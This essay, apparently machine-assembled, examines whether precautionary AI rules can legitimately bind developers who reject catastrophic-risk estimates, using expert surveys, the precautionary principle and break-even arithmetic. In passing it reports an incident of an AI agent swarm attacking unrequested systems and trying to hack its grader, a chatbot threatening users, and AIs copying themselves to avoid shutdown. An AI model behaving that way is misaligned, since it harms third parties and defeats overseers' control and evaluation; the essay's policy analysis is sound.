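# The legitimacy of precautionary rules imposed on those who reject the risk estimate

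## The disagreement over catastrophic AI risk and the rules at issue

Governments sometimes restrict an activity before anyone has shown that it is likely to do harm, as they have with certain virus experiments and genetically modified crops. Since about 2023, many AI researchers and several heads of AI companies have warned that advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity or take control away from humans, and some of them want governments to act now. Other researchers and company heads think the chance of such a catastrophe is close to zero or unknowable. A rule based on the first group's estimates would also bind the second group. Whether a state is entitled to impose such a rule on people who reject the estimates, and on what grounds, is a question of political philosophy as much as of AI.

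Suppose the founders of a company that trains large AI models have read the arguments for catastrophe, find them far-fetched, and put the chance below one in ten thousand. A regulator orders them to stop the next training run or prove beforehand that the model will be safe. The founders lose money either way, and the second option may not be open to them, since they would have to rule out a harm that has never happened and that they regard as imaginary. They have looked at much the same evidence as the regulator and reached a different conclusion, unlike a factory owner who hides a known leak.

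On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a write-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and trained forecasters. Anthropic's leaders often warn about AI risk, so the order did not raise the harder case of a developer who rejects the warning. Such cases may well arise, since the institute's median expert gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

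The regulator in the example acts on a *risk estimate*, a stated probability, or range of probabilities, that an activity leads to a given harm. The founders are *skeptics*, which here means that they reject the estimate, with or without good reason. The rule is *precautionary* because the regulator adopted it before anyone had shown the harm to be likely. Withdrawing a drug that has already killed patients would not be precautionary in this sense.

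### Legitimacy

A decision is *legitimate* when people have a moral reason to comply with it even if they think it is mistaken. Someone who loses a lawsuit and believes the judge was wrong normally has such a reason to pay what the court orders. The founders want to know whether they likewise have a moral reason to comply with the rules.

Being correct is a different matter. Suppose an army officer with no authority occupied the founders' office and switched off their computers, and suppose AI really was about to cause a disaster. The founders would have had a reason to stop because of the danger, but none because he told them to. Lawfulness comes closer, and in a working democracy it mostly goes along with legitimacy, but a legislature can pass a valid statute that nobody has a moral reason to respect. Racial segregation was the law in much of the United States. Obedience is the poorest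 guide. The founders might comply only because the fines would ruin them, much as a shopkeeper pays a protection racket, while drivers break speed limits every day without making speed limits illegitimate. (Sociologists also use "legitimacy" for the plain fact that people accept an authority. The moral sense is the one at stake for the founders.)

Some critics think a weak risk estimate can by itself make a rule illegitimate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that officials who act on a forecaster's probability must be able to explain it to the public, and that nobody can do this for human extinction through AI. How much weight their objection deserves depends partly on how much the estimates differ.

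### How far apart the estimates are

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paid 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction, to forecast well and to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more. Few participants changed their minds over the months of argument.

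Track records don't yet show which group to believe. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate on those questions, that would have been little evidence of who is right about extinction by 2100.

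Larger surveys show the same spread. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, revisits the answers that 1,321 AI researchers gave in 2023 when asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk then put the same question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered around 10%. He doubts that this reflects independent judgment, since the models have probably absorbed published polls, and he warns that they may convey a consensus that people do not have. An official who asks a chatbot for the expert view could therefore overestimate how much experts agree.

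The most eminent researchers also disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the work behind modern AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their personal estimates of the probability of "doom" as 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and below 0.01% for LeCun. It lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. They do not all mean the same thing by "doom", but differences in definition cannot explain a gap that wide.

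Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning and found that their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off if they misbehaved, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives toward self-preservation and control. The first group tended to want human-level AI sooner.

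Field also found that 63% of his respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew little more than the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents knew the least about such concepts, and Field suggests that better explanation would help. He may be right, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people he emailed replied.

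In Field's survey, about 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. A regulator who counts everyone who thinks the risks are overstated as a skeptic will overestimate the number of skeptics.

In 2022, the median domain expert in the tournament gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%, as Rose Hadshar reported with the institute. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a different panel about a harm of the same size. The median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 if AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The two exercises are not strictly comparable,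 but they give no sign that experts as a body have become much more or less alarmed. The newer figures suggest that part of the disagreement over catastrophic risk is a disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

The superforecasters were the skeptics in 2022. By spring 2026, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. They also gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the general public. The institute's summary has no new superforecaster figure for the death of a tenth of humanity, so it is unclear from the summary whether they still doubt the very worst outcomes.

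Different definitions of "catastrophic" cause a lot of confusion in this debate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030. "Catastrophic" there includes a financial loss above $100 billion, which a single very bad cyberattack might cause. The institute's experts were asked about the death of a tenth of humanity, and they put the chance of that by 2030 at 1% even with rapid progress. A politician who quotes the first figure and one who quotes the second may be relying on experts who do not disagree.

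### The dispute of September 2026

The disagreement moved from surveys to the front pages in the second half of 2026. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter urging Washington to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slowdown.

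*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons for concern. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet.

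His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He says pacing does not mean halting, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on making AI systems do what people intend could greatly reduce the danger.

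*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collected the replies. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that pacing would be well worth its cost. He had also called for a compact between Washington and Beijing (Gonzalez, 2026, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*). Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing but not control by a handful of companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted each company to handle its own safety, arguing that liability already gives companies enough incentive.

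The bluntest opponent was Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. He told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 and called the warnings irresponsible and unscientific, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). He accepted that concerns about AI safety were legitimate, but he regards safety as mainly an engineering problem and wants governments to apply existing laws. Only weeks earlier, Huang had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) points out.

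David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if they wished, Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. But he rejected an antitrust exemption, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and an approval process that would replace product liability.

Huang and Sacks are on the same side politically, but they object for different reasons. Huang rejects the estimate, at least for this decade; his 0% covers only the years to 2030, while most of the surveys ask about the whole century. Sacks's case against a cartel would hold even if the chance of catastrophe were 20%. He also doubts the estimate, and told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that the fear was "becoming a panic", but his main argument does not depend on those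 doubts, and neither does Zuckerberg's. The writer Dave Karpf goes further and accepts much of the danger. In Karpf (2026), *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the company that is winning the race.

A government can argue with Zuckerberg about whether liability works, or with Karpf about who should hold the power. Legislatures routinely handle such disputes over means. But a government must defend the premise of the rule to a thoroughgoing skeptic, and it cannot prove that premise on present evidence.

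Financial interests on both sides make it harder to tell whether their stated views are sincere. Nvidia sells chips that might go unsold in a slowdown, and Anthropic may gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet. But people often sincerely believe what serves their interests. If a firm only pretends to doubt the risk estimate, the problem is enforcement, but a firm that sincerely doubts it can ask why the rule should bind it.

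### Five kinds of rule

A developer who doubts the risk can demand more or less justification depending on what the state requires. Disclosure rules, the mildest kind, require developers to publish or report their safety plans, test results or accidents. The federal framework that OpenAI favors includes incident reporting. The founders in the example could comply and still think the rules pointless. Amodei wants governments to require resident evaluators at other leading companies. These would be harder to dismiss, because outsiders working on site see things that a company would leave out of its own report.

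*Mandatory testing* requires developers to put their models through specified trials. Amodei proposed this in a June 2026 essay, for dangers including cyberattacks and biological weapons, along with a government power to block dangerous releases, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He published the essay together with a legislative proposal on testing. A skeptic who is right about his model should expect to pass, but somebody must decide how alarming a result has to be before the government steps in, and that decision again depends on the disputed risk estimate.

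Under *licensing*, a developer may not train or release a model until an authority approves it. This shifts the *burden of proof*, the duty to produce evidence and to lose if it falls short, from the government to the developer. A government that can only block a model after a bad test has to cite that test, while a licensing authority can refuse approval because it remains unconvinced. Evidence about harms that nobody has yet observed is usually inconclusive, so whoever carries the burden will often lose. Sacks was objecting to this kind of rule.

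A *pause*, or *moratorium*, is a temporary halt, formal or informal. It stops careful and careless developers alike, and the founders cannot escape it by showing that their own model is safe. Amodei's proposal falls short of a pause, although a strict enough limit on the rate of progress would affect a company that hit it in much the same way. A skeptic's main worry is how the halt ends. If it lasts until experts agree that the danger has passed, and they are as divided as the surveys suggest, it could last a very long time.

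A *ban* has no end date, or ends only on conditions that may never be met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a rule of this kind. It relies partly on the same contested numbers, including a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The harm from a ban would also extend far beyond developers' lost profits. Amodei, who takes the risks seriously, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a ban would also harm patients. The word "premature" in the proposal's title leaves room for superintelligence later, so in practice the difference between a ban like this and a long pause may depend mainly on who has to prove what before it is lifted.

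## The precautionary principle and the probability at which a rule pays

Governments often defend precautionary rules by appealing to the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof. West Germany built its environmental policy on a forerunner of the principle in the mid-1970s. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. Six years later, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin went further. They called for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, recounts this history in order to attack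 the principle, although he later defended part of it.

Every version of the precautionary principle has three parts: how serious the possible harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what the government should then do. Christian Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, credits this scheme to Daniel Steel, who calls it a tripod. Two people can share the principle and still disagree about a case because they set the thresholds differently. With advanced AI, the seriousness of the harm is hardly in dispute. The founders of the company in the earlier example would agree that human extinction is bad enough, but they think the evidence is too weak or the response too harsh.

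### Three readings

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sorts the many proposals by their intended purpose. Some are meant as decision rules, which pick out a course of action from what a government already knows. An order to the founders to stop their next training run could follow directly from such a rule.

Others want a different standard of evidence. Scientists normally guard against false positives, which assert a link that does not exist, because such errors distort later research. A regulator who clears a poisonous chemical usually does more damage than one who bans a harmless one, so several philosophers think regulators should worry more about false negatives, which miss a link that does exist. Critics object that officials who keep discounting reassuring evidence will end up with a distorted picture of the world. The best answer is for officials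 to act cautiously without changing what they believe about the risk. Toxicologists, for example, set a limit for humans by dividing the dose that laboratory animals tolerate by a safety factor, usually 100, but they do not treat the result as an estimate of the dose at which people fall ill.

The remaining reading of the principle moves the burden of proof to the developer. Critics complain that nobody can prove a new technology safe, and defenders answer that the developer need only meet a stated standard, well short of certainty. Moving the burden also forces companies to look for dangers, which they have little reason to do if they may sell a product until somebody proves it dangerous. But someone must still set the standard, and for AI that is harder than moving the burden, because there is no agreed test that a model could pass to show that it would never escape human control.

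The Rio text, taken literally, commits governments to much less than any of this. It only bars them from using uncertainty alone as an excuse for doing nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein finds that trivial because everyone already accepts it. Steel disagrees, and the history of asbestos and other slow disasters supports him, since the lack of conclusive proof did delay action. This weak version answers a developer who thinks the government must wait until the danger is certain, but it gives him no reason to accept any particular rule.

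### Avoiding the worst case

The best-known decision rule in this debate is *maximin*, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes an illustration that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave in 2006, in which you choose between two gambles. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the outcomes are, you should choose the second.

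Someone who followed maximin everywhere would never cross a road. Gardiner, adapting an argument by the political philosopher John Rawls, therefore confines it to cases that meet four conditions:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little for anything they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could turn out unacceptably badly.
- The threats under consideration are realistic.

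These conditions divide the AI skeptics. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that nobody can put a usable probability on extinction through AI. If they are right, the case meets the condition about missing probabilities, which helps the advocate of maximin. Jensen Huang denies that the threat is realistic when he gives it a "0% chance", and if he is right, Gardiner's argument does not apply. A developer cannot comfortably make both points because, as Sunstein observes, anyone who can dismiss a threat as unrealistic knows something about its probability.

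The gains from AI weaken the case for banning it. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary benefits in money, health and safety, and a patient waiting for a cure does not "care little" about those. A disclosure rule is much easier to defend on Gardiner's terms because it gives up little. Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met his conditions, but Sunstein remarks that the crops example now looks badly out of date. That is a reason to be careful about declaring that a new threat meets them.

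*Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (Sunstein 2005) proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. It suggested that regulators facing such risks might do best to follow maximin and eliminate the worst scenario. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gave two further reasons for precaution that do not depend on missing probabilities. People sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of catastrophic loss matters, and politicians put off measures whose costs are immediate and whose benefits come much later.

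He never extended this to regulation in general. *Maximin* (Sunstein 2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" outside a few special conditions. One problem is that a society that paid heavily to remove each of a thousand catastrophic threats of unknown likelihood might have no money left to deal with an extremely bad threat that had a 90% chance of happening. So Sunstein now asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if some of the measures turn out to be unnecessary.

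### Objections and replies

Sunstein originally objected that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because every option, including regulation and inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment. A government that blocks a genetically modified crop may leave people hungry, but if it permits the crop, it accepts whatever danger the crop carries. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They give more weight to losses than to missed gains, and to unfamiliar dangers than to familiar ones.

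Defenders reply that he attacked a version that few people hold. Most formulations cover only severe harms, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Steel adds that, for consistency, a government must set its thresholds so that the version of the principle that supports a precaution does not also condemn it. Munthe treats paralysis as a fault that a good version must avoid, and he stresses that precaution has moral drawbacks of its own. The reply succeeds, but it makes the principle harder to use against AI. If advanced AI might prevent a catastrophic pandemic, a version strict enough to justify banning AI may also forbid the ban.

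The objection also has a mathematical form, which Martin Peterson published in 2006. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) extends it to cases where people cannot fully compare likelihoods or values. Suppose a government always rejects whichever of two policies is more likely to end in catastrophe, and treats them as tied if catastrophe is equally likely under both. If two AI policies have the same chance of catastrophe but one is more likely to yield a cure for cancer, the government has to call it a tie, although anyone would prefer the one more likely to yield the cure.

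A defender can repair this by letting other outcomes break ties. But Stewart also proves a conflict for a version without the clause about ties. That proof assumes, roughly, that a sufficiently small extra chance of disaster can be worth taking for a gain elsewhere. Most people act on that assumption whenever they drive to a restaurant. Anyone who accepts it must give up the absolute priority of avoiding catastrophe and ask how likely the catastrophe is.

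Another worry is that anyone with a frightening story could veto anything. Defenders answer that a threat must meet a minimum standard of plausibility, which excludes what the philosopher Jeroen Hopster calls a "dreamed-up catastrophe". David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as its coherence with existing knowledge or an analogy with earlier cases. He allows that a plausible threat can still be very unlikely.

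*Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, by the political theorist Matthew Rendall (2017), suggests asking whether people have more reason to fear acting than abstaining. For most tales of doom, they don't. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause a depression, then militarist governments, then nuclear war, but scientists understand why higher concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones. Advanced AI is a harder case because people dispute the mechanism. The two groups in Field's survey differed over whether AI systems would develop drives of their own. Incidents such as the swarm that attacked systems nobody had pointed it at make an AI catastrophe less fanciful, but they don't show how likely the worst outcome is.

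If a threat is plausible and the possible loss is immense, even a tiny probability might override every other concern, much as Blaise Pascal argued that the prospect of infinite bliss makes it rational to bet on God at almost any odds. Rendall replies that this reasoning breaks down only when the stakes are literally infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so every action with any chance of averting the disaster comes out equally urgent. Human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so its likelihood still matters.

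He illustrates the finite case with fire insurance. One adviser puts the chance that your house will burn down at one in 10,000, and another at one in 1,000. You think there is a 60% chance that the first is right and a 40% chance that the second is. A policy costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 to you after a fire. Its expected value is about $230, so it is worth buying even though you think the first adviser is probably right. A developer who doubts a risk estimate can likewise have reason to accept a rule based on it, if he gives the estimate some chance of being correct and the burden of the rule is small enough.

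### The break-even probability

The insurance is worth its price if the chance of a fire is above $200 divided by $500,000, or 0.04%. The same calculation works for regulation. Call the probability of a catastrophe without the rule *p*, the size of the loss *L*, and the share of the risk that the rule removes *r*. Without the rule, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the probability falls to (1 − *r*)*p*, so the expected loss falls to (1 − *r*)*pL*. The difference between the two, *rpL*, is the rule's expected benefit. If the rule costs *C*, it pays when *rpL* is greater than *C*, and therefore when

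*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. *C* has to include everything people give up, from paperwork to cures that arrive late.

Regulators can sometimes do without a probability. Sunstein points out that a rule costing $100 million should go ahead if its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. But this method doesn't work when the possible benefits range from far below the cost to far above it and nobody can estimate the odds. The break-even probability at least shows how high the odds would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost.

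The figures in the table are invented to show the arithmetic. The loss is $100 trillion in every row, a little less than a year's world output. The last three columns show whether a person who believes a given probability should accept the rule.

| Rule | Cost (*C*) | Share of risk removed (*r*) | Break-even probability | Person at 0.01% | Person at 0.38% | Person at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
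| Disclosure | $1 billion | 5% | 0.02% | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Testing | $50 billion | 20% | 0.25% | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Ban | $5 trillion | 80% | 6.25% | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The founders put the risk at 0.01% or below. The median superforecaster estimated a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert estimated 3%. The expert's estimate is about eight times the superforecaster's, but on these figures the two should agree about all three rules. Their disagreement would matter only for a rule whose break-even probability fell between their estimates, such as a licensing scheme with a break-even probability of 1%.

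A rule that pays may still be the wrong one to adopt, because another may pay more. For someone who puts the risk at 7%, the gain over doing nothing is $600 billion from the ban but $1.35 trillion from testing alone. The ban is worth more than testing only if the risk is above about 8.25%.

These results are sensitive to the inputs. A loss of $100 trillion is $12,500 for each person alive, which is absurdly low if everyone dies. If a life is valued at $1 million instead, the loss of eight billion people comes to $8,000 trillion, and every break-even probability falls by a factor of 80. The ban then pays at 0.08%, so the superforecaster should accept it, and testing pays at 0.003%, so even a founder who puts the risk at 0.01% should accept testing. But the lives that AI would have saved must then be counted as a cost at the same value. If the ban delayed medical advances and 100 million people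 died as a result (another invented figure), those deaths would cost $100 trillion. The ban's break-even probability would then be about 1.6%, so the expert should accept it and the superforecaster should not.

People can also disagree about *r*. Suppose that dangerous models learn to pass the tests, so that testing removes only 1% of the risk. The break-even probability for testing then rises to 5%, and the person whose estimate is 3% should reject it. If a ban drove development to more careless countries, it might remove no risk, and then no probability would justify it. Zuckerberg's case for relying on liability is in effect a claim that *r* is small for any further rule.

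In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that the principle may neither require nor even permit a ban on risky AI. Each decision to develop or release a slightly better system adds very little to the total risk, so no single decision crosses the threshold for precaution, and the benefits favor going ahead. The combined risk of all these decisions may well cross it, however. The principle doesn't specify whether officials should consider the probability of harm from one model or from all of them, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians, with their short time horizons, will choose the wider view.

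This is a serious problem for a principle with a threshold, but less so for the break-even calculation. Suppose that 1,000 models share the superforecaster's 0.38% risk equally and that testing costs $50 million per model. With a $100 trillion loss, testing each model has an expected benefit of $76 million, so it pays for each model individually as well as for all of them together.

The calculation gives the same answer at both scales only if the risks simply add up. Vredenburgh, following the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, also describes accumulating risks, where many connected systems gradually weaken the institutions around them until a shock those institutions could once have absorbed causes a crisis. Banks weakened the financial system in this way by running down their reserves. The risk added by one more system then depends on how many are already in use, and a regulator who looks at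 models one at a time will miss the danger. Vredenburgh recommends monitoring and stress-testing the whole system, as central banks do with lenders.

### How much evidence to demand

How much evidence a government needs before it regulates depends on how bad a mistake would be, although many developers would say that it should not regulate on speculative numbers and should wait for good evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad an error would be. He thought people should demand more assurance that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

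Suppose an official will act only when she is at least 95% sure that a danger is real. If she chose that threshold by weighing false alarms against missed dangers, she must regard a false alarm as 19 times worse, since 95% is 19 times 5%. That may be right for a minor nuisance, but it is an odd weighting for human extinction. A developer who demands 95% certainty is making a value judgment, whether or not he notices, and so is a regulator who acts at 1%.

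Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. That would make the value judgment easier to see, but it would not remove values from the science. Heather Douglas showed in 2000 how they enter earlier, using studies of rats exposed to dioxin. Pathologists had to decide whether ambiguous slides of liver tissue showed tumors, and their decisions affected the estimate of the danger. People who estimate AI risk make similar choices, for instance when they decide whether a model's misbehavior in a contrived test counts as evidence.

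The AI researchers Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that high standards of evidence can also prevent the evidence from ever appearing. They criticize a 2024 article in which 17 researchers called for a "high evidentiary standard" for risks before governments adopt highly committal policies. They also criticize Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who called for rules "rooted in science and fact" when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047.

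The existing evidence, they argue, is lopsided. Companies choose what to publish, and Microsoft never issued a public report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study easily measured harms first. There is no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Industry also pays for much of the research. Five of the 17 researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose.

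Casper and colleagues then distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. They concede that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce understanding. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Companies have a motive not to create such records voluntarily, since lawyers warn them that written accounts of a danger can be used against them in court.

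They also answer the complaint about burdens by saying that the leading companies have already promised to do much of this. They answer the fear that disclosure will lead to harsher rules by saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be shielded from information.

This is a good argument for disclosure, and a sincere skeptic should find it hard to resist, since he expects the reports to prove him right. Parts of it are weaker. The paper calls the cost of mistakenly registering some companies "practically negligible", but it measures that cost against a list of societal dangers that the skeptic does not accept. It also compares calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. The tobacco testimony it quotes dates from 1965, after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody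 has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, and a developer who says so may be correct.

The argument also does little to support licensing or a ban, which limit what developers may build or release, but a pause is less clear-cut. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall proposes requiring less evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more of it. A one-year pause during which outside researchers tested existing models could qualify. If nobody used the year to learn anything, the developers could fairly ask why the government had needed so little evidence to stop them.

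## Whose probability estimate a rule should use

A regulator who has worked out a rule's break-even probability still needs an estimate to compare it with, and informed people's estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more. If she adopts the estimate of the expert she finds most convincing, the founders of the AI company can ask why she gave no weight to their own reading of the evidence. If she combines the estimates, the method she chooses may decide whether the founders have to stop their training run.

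### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers usually start with a simpler case, in which two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. They are equally good at arithmetic and saw the same bill, which makes them *epistemic peers* on this question. *Conciliationists* think that each friend should now be less sure and move toward the other's answer, because neither has independent reason to think the other made the mistake. *Steadfasters* reply that a friend who did the sum correctly may keep her answer, because the other's mistake does not change the correct answer.

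Carlson (2020), in *Political Justificationism*, describes a middle position that he takes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. On this view, if the two sides are evenly matched, each should move toward the other's view. But if one side has more expertise or information, that side need not change its view.

When two estimates are far apart, conciliation changes the lower one by a much larger factor. Suppose the founders put the risk at 0.01% and give the median AI expert's 3% a one-in-ten chance of being right. Their new estimate is about 0.31%, thirty times the old one and high enough to justify the testing rule in the earlier table, which breaks even at 0.25%. If the expert gives the founders' figure the same one-in-ten chance, she moves only from 3% to 2.7%. Anyone with a frightening number could raise the founders' estimate this way if they had to give every alarmist's figure a one-in-ten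 chance, but they owe that much only to people whose judgment they have reason to respect.

It is less clear that people should conciliate, or move their estimates toward each other's, when they reason in completely different ways. The philosopher Robert Fogelin used the term *deep disagreement* for a conflict between people's most basic principles about what counts as evidence. Carlson reports that Martin Ebeling and Klemens Kappel both think the duty to conciliate weakens in such cases. If two people share a method, different answers suggest that one of them made a mistake. Different answers are weaker evidence of a mistake when the methods also differ, because each person should have expected roughly the answer the other gave.

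That lets the founders keep their belief, but a regulator still has to decide whether to impose the rule. It also matters to her whether the disagreement over AI is deep, because if it isn't, more research or debate might settle it.

### Why the forecasters stayed apart

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would narrow disagreement about AI risk. It paid 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not to spend eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls. The worried participants were specialists, and nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. Over the eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that the arguments were not what had changed their estimates.

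The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* examines possible explanations for the disagreement. Laziness and misunderstanding don't explain it well, since the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments accurately.

The two sides also don't mainly disagree about the next few years. The researchers asked both groups to propose *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to a top crux to narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 percentage points. Questions about progress on ordinary benchmarks and the near-term economic effects of AI were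 even weaker cruxes.

The groups agreed on some important matters. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of some severe outcome, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the skeptics 30%. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the world in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, which matters a great deal to a regulator deciding what to do this year.

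The two groups differed on timing because they had different ideas about what counts as good evidence. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried participants from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The worried participants also put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics distrusted as a way of predicting the future. This is close to what Fogelin calls deep disagreement, but the skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them.

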